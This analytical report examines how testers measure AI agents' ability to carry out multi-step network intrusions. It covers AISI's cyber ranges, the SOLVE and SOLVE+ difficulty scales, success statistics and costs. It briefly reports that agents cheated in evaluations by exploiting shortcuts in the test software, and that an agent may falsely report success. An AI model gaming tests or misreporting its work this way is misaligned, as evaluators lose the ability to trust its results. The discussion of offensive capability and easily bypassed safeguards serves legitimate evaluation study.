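Feedback also affects when a run ends. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues use, the agent got no feedback on partial progress but learned whether it had completed the task, so it could continue if it wrongly thought it had finished. A real intruder would often know whether he had the right data, but an unsupervised agent might stop too early and wrongly report success.

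### Proof of success

An agent's own report is unreliable, so the test needs independent evidence. Liu and colleagues use a separate program that examines the target after the agent claims success. For a web application with a weakness in its database, the program checks whether the attack can read a random string stored there. On the networks, it looks for markers on each machine. Some tasks require a marker in a place that only an administrator can reach, which distinguishes an agent with full control from one with an ordinary account.

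Jiang and colleagues hide an objective on each of the three machines, and their program checks whether the agent reached them in order. This shows how far each run got, but finding out why it stopped requires reading the record of the run. Ghanem says AISI uses automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck, which helps when there are hundreds of runs. Irregular sorts failures into types, such as losing track of earlier information or choosing the wrong branch of the attack tree, but says its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

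Requiring strict proof can also exclude real successes. In the web tasks, Liu and colleagues' program gives credit only for weaknesses on their list. Their agents found others, including some in popular software that nobody had reported before. These earned no points, though they would have been useful to an attacker. If an agent reached the heating firm's customers through a flaw the testers had missed, this kind of test would record a failure.

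### Fourteen hours or twenty

The time a human would need gives a rough idea of how much work an agent has done. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, but in later posts AISI estimated about 20. Its post on Mythos Preview gives the higher figure without explaining the change. The range has 32 steps in both accounts, so AISI probably revised its estimate for the same attack, perhaps after looking again at the slower steps.

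A change of this size is not surprising. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, to estimate how long its smaller hacking tasks take a human, AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert judgement for the rest. Even the timings are uncertain, because another expert might have been faster or slower, and AISI has only a few timings for its longest tasks. An attack with 32 steps leaves even more room for error. A model that completes The Last Ones has done the same thing whether a report calls it a 14-hour or a 20-hour attack, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress.

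The original estimate shows that the steps are unequal in length. The best run in Folkerts and colleagues' paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent, but those steps account for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, or 43 per cent. On average, the completed steps would take a person 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten would take 48 minutes each. Converting these figures to the 20-hour estimate would require knowing which steps AISI now thinks take longer.

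### Average steps and completion rate

Testers can report how many steps an agent completes on average or how often it reaches the end. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps, so 22 is not typical of either group.

The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. When Mythos Preview failed, it did not get much further than Opus 4.6 usually did. Most of the six-step difference between their averages comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview got past the late obstacles and finished.

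An average can make an agent look closer to success than it is, because the early steps of The Last Ones are quicker than the later ones. It is also a weak measure of harm, because an attacker who wants the contents of one database gets nothing from completing 22 steps if the database is at step 32.

The completion rate has the opposite weakness, since it cannot distinguish between agents that all fail. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but both models had a completion rate of zero.

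A score of zero can also mislead readers about why a model failed. According to AISI, the first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

Even partial progress can be harmful. In the heating firm's case, an agent that gets no further than the employee's mailbox has failed to steal the customer records, but it can already send false payment requests to suppliers. Testers could report how often agents reach each milestone and what an attacker could do from there. Jiang and colleagues report the first of these. Kimi-K3 reached their three objectives in 73.8, 64.2 and 55.7 per cent of runs. Its score for progress along the chain is the average, 64.6 per cent, but the separate figures are more useful because they show where the runs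 ended.

### How much ten runs can show

A completion rate from ten attempts is a rough estimate, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 failed to take over a machine using a ready-made attack program, then succeeded in another run by writing its own. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, assuming the runs are independent.

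| Result | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | 7 to 65 per cent |
| 6 of 10 | 60 per cent | 26 to 88 per cent |
| 12 of 12 | 100 per cent | 74 to 100 per cent |

These intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the true success rate at which an agent would succeed three or more times in 2.5 per cent of such tests. The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times in 2.5 per cent of them. The calculation is simplest for 12 of 12. If the true rate is p, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². Setting this equal to 0.025 gives a lower end of p = 0.74, so an agent that fails about one attempt in four could plausibly achieve a perfect record.

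The first two results in the table are real. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

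The shaded bands on AISI's charts of The Last Ones show the range from the worst run to the best, not confidence intervals. This range can only grow as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval normally narrows. For several older models, AISI made 15 or more attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, so the right-hand end of the lines for those models is less certain.

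An attacker may need only one success. If an agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, three independent attempts give it a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. But the true rate could be from 7 to 65 per cent, so that chance could be as low as about a fifth or as high as 96 per cent. On Liu and colleagues' networks, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7 per cent over three attempts, and achieved 43.9 per cent when a success in any of the three was enough. On a defended network the second figure would be too high, because a failed first attempt might lead the firm to close the portal.

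The runs must also be independent for this to hold. RAND's researchers saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made on the same target. If testers do not restore the network after each attempt, a later run may start with access gained in an earlier one. Liu and colleagues' system resets the target every time.

More runs on The Last Ones would narrow the interval only for that network. To learn how an agent would do on other networks, testers need more networks that differ from one another. Kimi-K3's result of 55.7 per cent on RangeFactory's 1,148 networks would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the networks were independent. But each attack chain appears in four networks, and a model that cannot exploit a particular weakness in the chain will probably fail in all four. If the networks count as only 287 independent tests, the margin is about 6 points.

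## What counts as medium complexity?

No common standard defines medium complexity for a cyber-attack. A developer may report that its model solves "medium" tasks and mean puzzles on one machine, while another tester may use the word for an intrusion through a whole network. A completion rate means little without knowing how hard the attack was, so several testers have built their own scales.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* distinguishes two ways to measure difficulty, experiment and judgement. In an experiment, people attempt the task and the testers record how many succeed or how quickly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rated the tasks in Cybench by how long the fastest team took in the original competition. Irregular sees several problems with solution times. Teams choose when to start a task, some of the time may be spent waiting for a long calculation to run, and competitions attract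 teams of different strength. A new task also needs a new competition. Judgement takes less work, because one expert who knows the solution can grade the task, but the meaning of "medium" then depends on that expert.

Irregular's remedy was SOLVE, a set of questions with a formula that turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole attacks, and its *FrontierCyber* describes a scale for real systems without planted weaknesses. The table compares these with three other scales, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in the last row, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

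| Scale | What it rates | Levels | "Medium", or the nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLVE | One challenge about finding and exploiting a weakness in code | Easy, medium, hard, expert | 4.0 to 6.9: an experienced security researcher can solve it |
| SOLVE+ | A whole attack and each step in it | The same bands, with scores above 10 possible | 4.0 to 6.9, as in SOLVE |
| Irregular's challenge library | Single challenges and simulated networks | Strawman, easy, medium, hard, expert | Needs several steps, such as combining weaknesses |
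| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real systems | Easy, medium, hard, elite | A prediction, which Irregular checks after the test |
| AISI's tiers | Capture-the-flag tasks | Technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | No medium; practitioner is nearest |
| CVSS attack complexity | One flaw in one product | Low, high | None |

### Attack complexity in CVSS

CVSS already uses "attack complexity" as one of several inputs to a flaw's score. Version 4.0 allows only two values, high if an attacker must get around a protection built into the system to exploit the flaw, and low otherwise. At the heating firm, the rating would describe the weakness in the supplier portal but not the search for credentials, the takeover of the mailbox or the route to the customer database.

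The overall CVSS score does have a medium band, from 4.0 to 6.9, and SOLVE uses the same cut-off points. The shared cut-offs can be confusing because CVSS measures how serious a flaw is, while SOLVE measures how difficult a challenge is. Being easy to exploit raises a CVSS score but lowers a SOLVE score. A challenge built around a well-known flaw in an outdated portal could therefore be easy on SOLVE even though CVSS rates the flaw as critical.

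Irregular also gives SOLVE scores only to complete challenges, not to individual flaws. Its example is Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. How hard Heartbleed is to exploit depends on what the attacker knows, which program they are attacking and what they want from it.

### How SOLVE produces a score

To solve one of these challenges, a person or an agent has to read the code, find the weakness and build a working attack. The evaluator scores the difficulty of each of these three steps from 0 to 10, and adds a fourth score for the specialist knowledge required, for example in cryptography. Each score is based on narrower questions. The score for finding the weakness depends on how complicated the weakness is, how many types of flaw it combines and how far apart its parts are, from within a single function to across programs on different machines.

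The formula is a kind of smooth maximum, so the overall score stays close to the highest of the four. If building the attack scores 6 and the other three score 1 each, the result is near 6, whereas an ordinary average would be 2.25. This makes sense for a task that the solver has to complete in full, because someone who cannot do the hardest part will fail even if the rest is easy.

Irregular compared its scores with results for 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition. The scores accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, and about 72 per cent of the variation in the fastest solution time (both on logarithmic scales). The two competition results accounted for only 88 per cent of the variation in each other, so the scores could hardly have matched them much more closely. But the sample was small, and a few challenges scored well above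 or below what the competition results would suggest. Irregular also accepts that different experts may score the same challenge differently.

Its narrow scope is a bigger limitation for judging intrusions. The published version, 0.5, covers only challenges in which the solver can see the code, and excludes simulated network attacks. It could rate the weakness in the supplier portal if the agent had the portal's code, but not the route from there to the customer records.

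### The medium challenges in DeepMind's test

Irregular bases the five levels of its challenge library on SOLVE scores. An easy challenge might use a common weakness in an unfamiliar setting, a medium one might require exploiting several weaknesses together, and a hard one calls for several different kinds of insight. The library also contains simulated networks and tests of evading detection, which SOLVE does not cover, so their levels must depend partly on other judgements.

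Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from this library for Google DeepMind's tests. Irregular was then called Pattern Labs. Two were "strawman" challenges, which check only that a model can follow simple instructions. Another 8 were easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. In 2025, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both strawman challenges, 4 easy, 4 medium and 1 hard.

That is a success rate of 14 per cent at the medium level, from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The model was also limited to 30 commands per challenge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that it often made small errors in the wording of commands, or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed. A model that wastes ten commands this way has only 20 left for a challenge with several steps.

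Many challenges in the library involve a single machine or service, because Irregular wants to measure exploitation skill on its own. A model could therefore solve a medium challenge without moving from one machine to another, which would demonstrate much less than completing a whole intrusion rated medium.

### How SOLVE+ scores a whole attack

SOLVE+ covers six capabilities: vulnerability research and exploit development, which come from SOLVE, plus gathering information, avoiding detection, manipulating people, and planning the whole operation. Before testing any model, the evaluator divides the attack into steps and scores what each step demands, using written guidelines for each score.

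Information gathering, for example, is scored partly on how widely the attacker has to search. A task that supplies the exact target scores 0. Searching a compromised machine for stored credentials scores about 3, and combining information from the internet with findings from inside the network scores about 5. A task whose target actively conceals itself scores 9 or 10.

Planning gets one score for the whole attack. The other five capabilities, with scores c₁ to c₅, combine into a score for each step:

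step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. Because e⁰ is 1, each capability that the step does not need adds 1 to the sum, and subtracting 4 offsets this. If a step scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection, with zeros elsewhere, its total is 3.2. Two capabilities at 3.0 give 3.7. The total therefore depends mostly on the hardest part of the step, with a small increase from the rest.

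The same kind of formula combines the scores of n steps, s₁ to sₙ, and adds a fifth of the planning score, P:

attack score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Planning can add at most two points, which Irregular describes as its current best estimate.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario that MITRE built from the reported methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker takes whatever is easy to reach on one machine, decides whether the victim is worth more effort, and then secures lasting access, steals credentials and moves to a second machine. The hardest step, moving to the second machine, scores 3.4, in the easy band. The other nine steps raise this to about 4.6. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.8, for a total of 5.4, which is medium.

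An attack can be of medium complexity even if a newcomer could manage each step separately, because the attacker has to complete every step and keep the plan coherent. A single challenge with one awkward flaw could also score 5.4, though it would test quite different skills. In an earlier notice about SOLVE+, Irregular warned that the single score may mislead and recommended looking at the separate capability scores.

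SOLVE+ is also the only scale in the table with a separate score for manipulating people, so it could count the emails sent in the employee's name, but they would barely affect the result. Adding an email step with a score of 2.0 to the APT29 scenario would raise its total by less than 0.1. Publishing the customer records would add nothing unless the man tried to hide his part in it, because posting a file requires none of the six capabilities. SOLVE+ therefore has the same mismatch between difficulty and harm as a score based on human time.

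### AISI's tiers and human time

AISI defines its four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years. Practitioner tasks fall between them.

AISI also estimates how long tasks would take a human expert, and ranking tasks by time can give a different order from ranking them by tier. Reading through thousands of files for a password might take days but need little experience. An expert might take an hour to spot a subtle flaw that an apprentice would never find. The tier better indicates who could do the task without AI, while the time estimate better indicates how much labour an agent saves.

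Neither gives a whole intrusion a single obvious level. In one of its cyber ranges, AISI rated the difficulty of each of nine flags along the route separately, based on how complex the actions leading to it were. A model that succeeds on tasks at one tier can also still fail on a long route. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks but usually failed to finish The Last Ones.

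### Where medium ends

SOLVE and SOLVE+ both require an evaluator who knows how the attack works, which is impossible if the builders have not planted a route and nobody has found one. For FrontierCyber, Irregular instead predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as how readable the code is, how closely researchers have examined it, what access the agent starts with and how strong the protections are. After the tests, it compares the predictions with what the models achieved and how. A prediction for a single challenge can easily be wrong, so Irregular draws conclusions only from the whole set.

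The top of the range is easier to recognise. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Medium complexity should stop well short of these attacks, which all use an unknown flaw or a new strategy against well-protected targets.

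### A working definition

The following definition is a new synthesis of these scales, and no testing body uses it. An intrusion is of medium complexity if it meets six conditions:

- It has several steps, and the later ones need something that the intruder gained earlier.
- It involves more than one machine or account.
- It relies on known kinds of weakness, such as outdated software or badly stored passwords.
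- It requires no new vulnerability research, meaning that the intruder does not have to find an unknown flaw in well-maintained software or invent a technique.
- The target has little active defence. It may have automatic protection, but nobody is watching for the intruder and responding.
- The work would take a human expert between a few hours and a few days.

The conditions are not equally important. An intrusion that requires new research or faces a capable response team is above medium complexity, because each demands skills that a longer chain of routine steps does not. An attack that stays on one machine and in one account falls outside the definition however difficult it is, and a scale such as SOLVE suits it better. The time estimate is a check on the other conditions. If it is much longer than a few days, the attack may contain a difficulty that they don't cover, or it may just involve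 a lot of searching.

| Condition | Heating firm | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Yes, from the portal to the database | Yes, 32 steps | Yes, but no fixed route |
| Machines and accounts | Portal, mail system, database | Several machines in a company network | Three separate groups of accounts and machines |
| Known kinds of weakness | Yes | Yes, on a planted route | Apparently not enough |
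| New research | No | No, though the agent must analyse an unfamiliar program | Yes, in the successful runs |
| Active defence | None | None | Automatic protection, no response team |
| Expert time | Ten working days | 14 to 20 hours | Unknown |
| Grade | Medium, at the upper edge | Medium | Above medium |

The heating firm case meets every condition for medium complexity except time, since a skilled intruder would need ten working days, which is more than a few. Medium is still a fair description if the intruder spends most of those days searching files for credentials, which is slow but not especially hard, but the attack belongs in a higher grade if the time goes into finding a flaw in a mail system that the firm keeps up to date.

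The Last Ones fits medium complexity more easily. Even the longer time estimate, 20 hours, is two and a half working days, and no defenders respond. It is least certain whether the attack requires new research, because the agent has to work out how an unfamiliar program functions. But AISI built the route through the network, so the agent is looking for a weakness that AISI already knows is there.

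Zero Energy, a later AISI range, is harder to grade. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated administrator workstation. It has no planted attack route. The agents that solved it ran experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI described this as "original and experimental security research", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

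That research is the main reason to place Zero Energy above medium, because its defences alone would not justify the higher rating. Its machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

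The range was also easier than AISI had intended. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error gave the agents extra access to internal systems at the start, though still no login credentials. This removed some of the work of getting in, but the agents still did original research after that.

The grade is uncertain because the test has no planted route, so there might be a simpler path through known weaknesses that would have made the research unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed in every attempt, which suggests that any such path is hard to find but does not rule one out. Help Net Security reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run takes 15.4 hours, but this is the model's own time, so it can't be used to grade the task by how long a person would need.

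### Dividing an attack into steps

The number of steps in an attack depends on how the tester divides it, which is an obvious problem for any scale based on steps. The Last Ones is counted as 32 steps, but another tester could reasonably count the nine milestones that McFadyen and colleagues describe in it instead. MITRE's APT29 scenario has ten steps, so it would rank above The Last Ones on the second count and below it on the first, but neither ranking shows which is harder.

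The SOLVE+ formula reduces this problem. If an evaluator split each of the ten APT29 steps in two and gave both halves the original score, the total would rise only from 5.4 to about 6.1, which is still medium. In practice each half should be easier than the whole, so the rise would be smaller. But an attack with a score of 6.8 could move from medium to hard just because the evaluator divided it into more steps.

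The working definition is based on whether later steps depend on earlier ones, not on the number of steps. At the heating firm, the agent needs administrator rights to find the credentials and needs the credentials to get into the mail system, however many steps a tester divides this into. The number of machines and accounts is also harder to change by relabelling, because it depends on how the firm set up its network.

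Applying this definition still takes some judgement. A builder could add a machine that the agent must pass through but that takes no effort to enter. Somebody also has to decide whether an attack with two short steps has "several". The definition is more useful for separating a long, routine intrusion from a single puzzle or an attack that needs new research than for ranking two medium intrusions.

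### Hard for people, easy for models

A more serious objection is that all these scales measure difficulty for humans, and a task that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. Irregular acknowledges this problem with SOLVE and says the two kinds of difficulty may diverge further. It kept the human scale for SOLVE+ because difficulty for models is a less established concept.

Rodriguez and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash may show this difference. The model succeeded on 40 per cent of the challenges about avoiding detection, 11 per cent of those about gathering information and only about 6 per cent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet Irregular treats staying hidden as the main thing that makes other steps harder for a human attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest the model did better at avoiding detection because those challenges depended less on long sequences of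 perfectly worded commands. The evidence is limited because each group contained few challenges and some groups may have had more easy ones.

Agents probably also handle large searches better than people do. A person looking for one password in thousands of files gets tired and starts to skim, while an agent can keep reading until its token budget runs out. If such searches take up most of the ten days at the heating firm, the attack might be much easier for an agent than the human estimate suggests. But a person can easily remember what they learned from one day to the next, while an agent may lose it when the scaffold summarises the record of the run.

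The definition should therefore not be used to predict which attacks a model can complete. Only tests can establish that, and a model might complete some attacks above medium while failing at others below it. A human scale is still useful for estimating uplift, because it describes what a person would have to do without the model. Irregular proposes reading SOLVE+ scores this way, treating a model that completes an expert-level step as giving its user expert-level ability at that step.

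This probably overestimates real uplift, because the man with the grudge would also have to get a model that does not refuse, give it suitable tools and notice if it went wrong. But medium intrusions matter even if the newest models can carry them out easily, because the man could not have done so himself.

Grades can also change over time. In FrontierCyber, Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time, because a challenge becomes easier once someone publishes the flaw or builds a tool to exploit it, and new protections can make it harder. If the techniques that the agents devised in Zero Energy became public and part of ordinary hacking tools, an intruder could use them without doing any research, and the range would drop to medium even though its network had not changed.

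## How far do today's agents get?

In February 2026, no AI agent that AISI had tested could finish The Last Ones, a medium-complexity intrusion. By December, AISI had reported that two models could solve Zero Energy, a harder network, in every completed run. The agents in both tests worked without cyber safeguards and faced no human defenders. Models that attackers can download and run themselves are some months behind.

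### The first two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step industrial range. The table shows their results alongside those of later models.

| Model | Range | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The Last Ones | 10 million | Averaged 1.7 of 32 steps, never finished |
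| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 10 million | Averaged 9.8 steps, never finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 100 million | Averaged 16 steps, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 100 million | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 100 million | Finished 2 or 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 100 million | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
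| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 100 million | Finished 3 of 10 runs |

Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. The researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens gave Opus 4.6 about six more steps. At 10 million tokens, the 18 months of development between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 added about eight. Several of the older models' averages at 100 million tokens rest on only five runs each.

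Giving Opus 4.6 more tokens would still probably not have got it to the end at a sensible price. If every further tenfold increase had added another six steps, its average run would have reached step 32, the last one, only at about 46 billion tokens. This estimate is crude because a lucky run can finish long before the average does, and the late steps take longer than the early ones. Mythos Preview, a better model, finished three runs within 100 million tokens.

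OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 2 of 10 runs according to some accounts and 3 according to others. The 95 per cent interval is 3 to 56 per cent for two successes and 7 to 65 per cent for three, so on either count GPT-5.5 could be better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models similar.

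The same article says AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of models getting generally better at programming and working independently. If so, a developer cannot keep a model from gaining this ability just by leaving hacking out of its training.

Progress on Cooling Tower was more abrupt. The most recent of the seven models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs, becoming the first model to complete both ranges, according to The Decoder. This jump was hard to predict from the low averages, because an agent stuck at an early obstacle scores close to zero however well it might handle the later steps. A somewhat better model that gets past the obstacle may complete the whole attack.

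Some successes may overstate what a model can do. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its page of post summaries. For example, an agent might use a shortcut in the test software to reach the objective without carrying out the intrusion. Testers therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

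### Growth in task length

Two ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI also tracks progress on its narrow suite of separate hacking tasks. For each model it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability succeeds at one-hour tasks about four times in five.

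In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If the horizon starts at L₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours (one working day) at the slower rate and to about 34 hours (more than four working days) at the faster one.

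Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend. The suite may be unable to settle the question, because both models scored close to 100 per cent. Once a model solves nearly every task, testers know its horizon is long but can't measure it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said the latest models were starting to exceed the limits of their tests.

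The trend also rests on relatively few models, and AISI has the least human timing data for the hardest tasks, as CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, points out. But leaving out any single model changes the estimated doubling time by less than a month.

The token budget is a more serious limitation for judging whole intrusions. AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but no model it tested on The Last Ones finished with a budget below 30 million. AISI also found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The published trend therefore describes progress in fairly short, cheap attempts. Someone willing to pay for longer ones might complete a given attack months earlier than the trend suggests.

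### Zero Energy

With both of its ranges solved, AISI needed a harder one. In April 2026 it had said it wanted to simulate networks with defensive software and people or systems responding to incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy includes defensive software but no one responding to incidents.

AISI spent five months building the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend, and AISI did not plant a route through it.

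The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research area. They proved it by recovering a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. According to Help Net Security, they received only this objective. They started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the two newer ones succeeded in every run they finished.

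| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 11 of 11 finished runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure. With so few runs, a model that fails about one attempt in four on this network could still succeed every time.

The models performed very differently under the same conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not prove that the older model lacked the necessary skills. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

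The successful agents' research drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, because the models devised a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

That threshold refers to complete attacks, but the agents did not have to carry out the first stage of this one. A misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning the agents started as if somebody had already broken in. They still had to obtain credentials and gain control of the research area, so the result is strong evidence about the middle stages of an intrusion but weak evidence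 about first entry. Mathur reports that AISI will test the two separately in the next version, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

AISI also turned off some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026. With the missing protections in place, the agents might have needed longer or had to find another route. However, AISI also made the task harder by keeping the internet off, so the agents could not look anything up.

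The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems. This could have helped the agents by giving them less to search, or hindered them by removing weaknesses that intruders commonly rely on, such as a forgotten machine or an employee who falls for a deceptive email.

The lack of a security team clearly favoured the agents. Nobody was there to act on an alert, so an agent could experiment for as long as it needed. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra nearly two days, which would have given a competent team plenty of time to notice and respond. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long, which would leave a team less time.

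The cyber safeguards were also off, so the public versions of these models would not perform the same way. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking requests. It reserves a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

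AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. It did not test any of these changes, nor did it measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI, which built the Zero Energy range, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used the range. The institute now says there is no evidence that progress will slow. Its forecasts have so far underestimated progress, but two closely related models solving one difficult range does not show how fast the next improvement will come. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range.

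GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one. A more useful comparison would use the time human attackers take on the same network. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

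### What a run costs

The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 61 per cent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fastest run cost about $50. Human experts cost far more. Rodriguez and colleagues valued a specialist's time at $500,000 a year, or $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of a specialist's time. The Last Ones, an easier attack, would take an expert 14 to 20 hours, or $3,500 to $5,000 of labour.

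These figures cover only the cost of using the model. A real attacker would also have to set up a scaffold, find a target and pay for failed attempts. If the true success rate were 74 per cent, and a failed run cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost $227 on average, about 35 per cent more than a single run.

The man with the grudge against the heating firm could probably afford several attempts, but he would struggle to get the model without its safeguards because he wouldn't have OpenAI's cooperation, as AISI did.

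### Open-weight models

An attacker could instead download an open-weight model. AISI tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found in mid-2026 that they performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

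Even a short lag can mean a considerable difference in ability. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is seven to four months behind can handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long (2^(−7/4.7) to 2^(−4/4.7)). The lag can grow if the best closed models improve suddenly. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether future open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

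The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the model's cyber capabilities and found that it trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

Kimi K3 was also the best model in Jiang and colleagues' test. It completed over half of the three-machine attacks when told about the weaknesses along the route, but far fewer without that help. An attacker with a downloaded model can therefore already complete some multi-step intrusions, especially if they know the target well.

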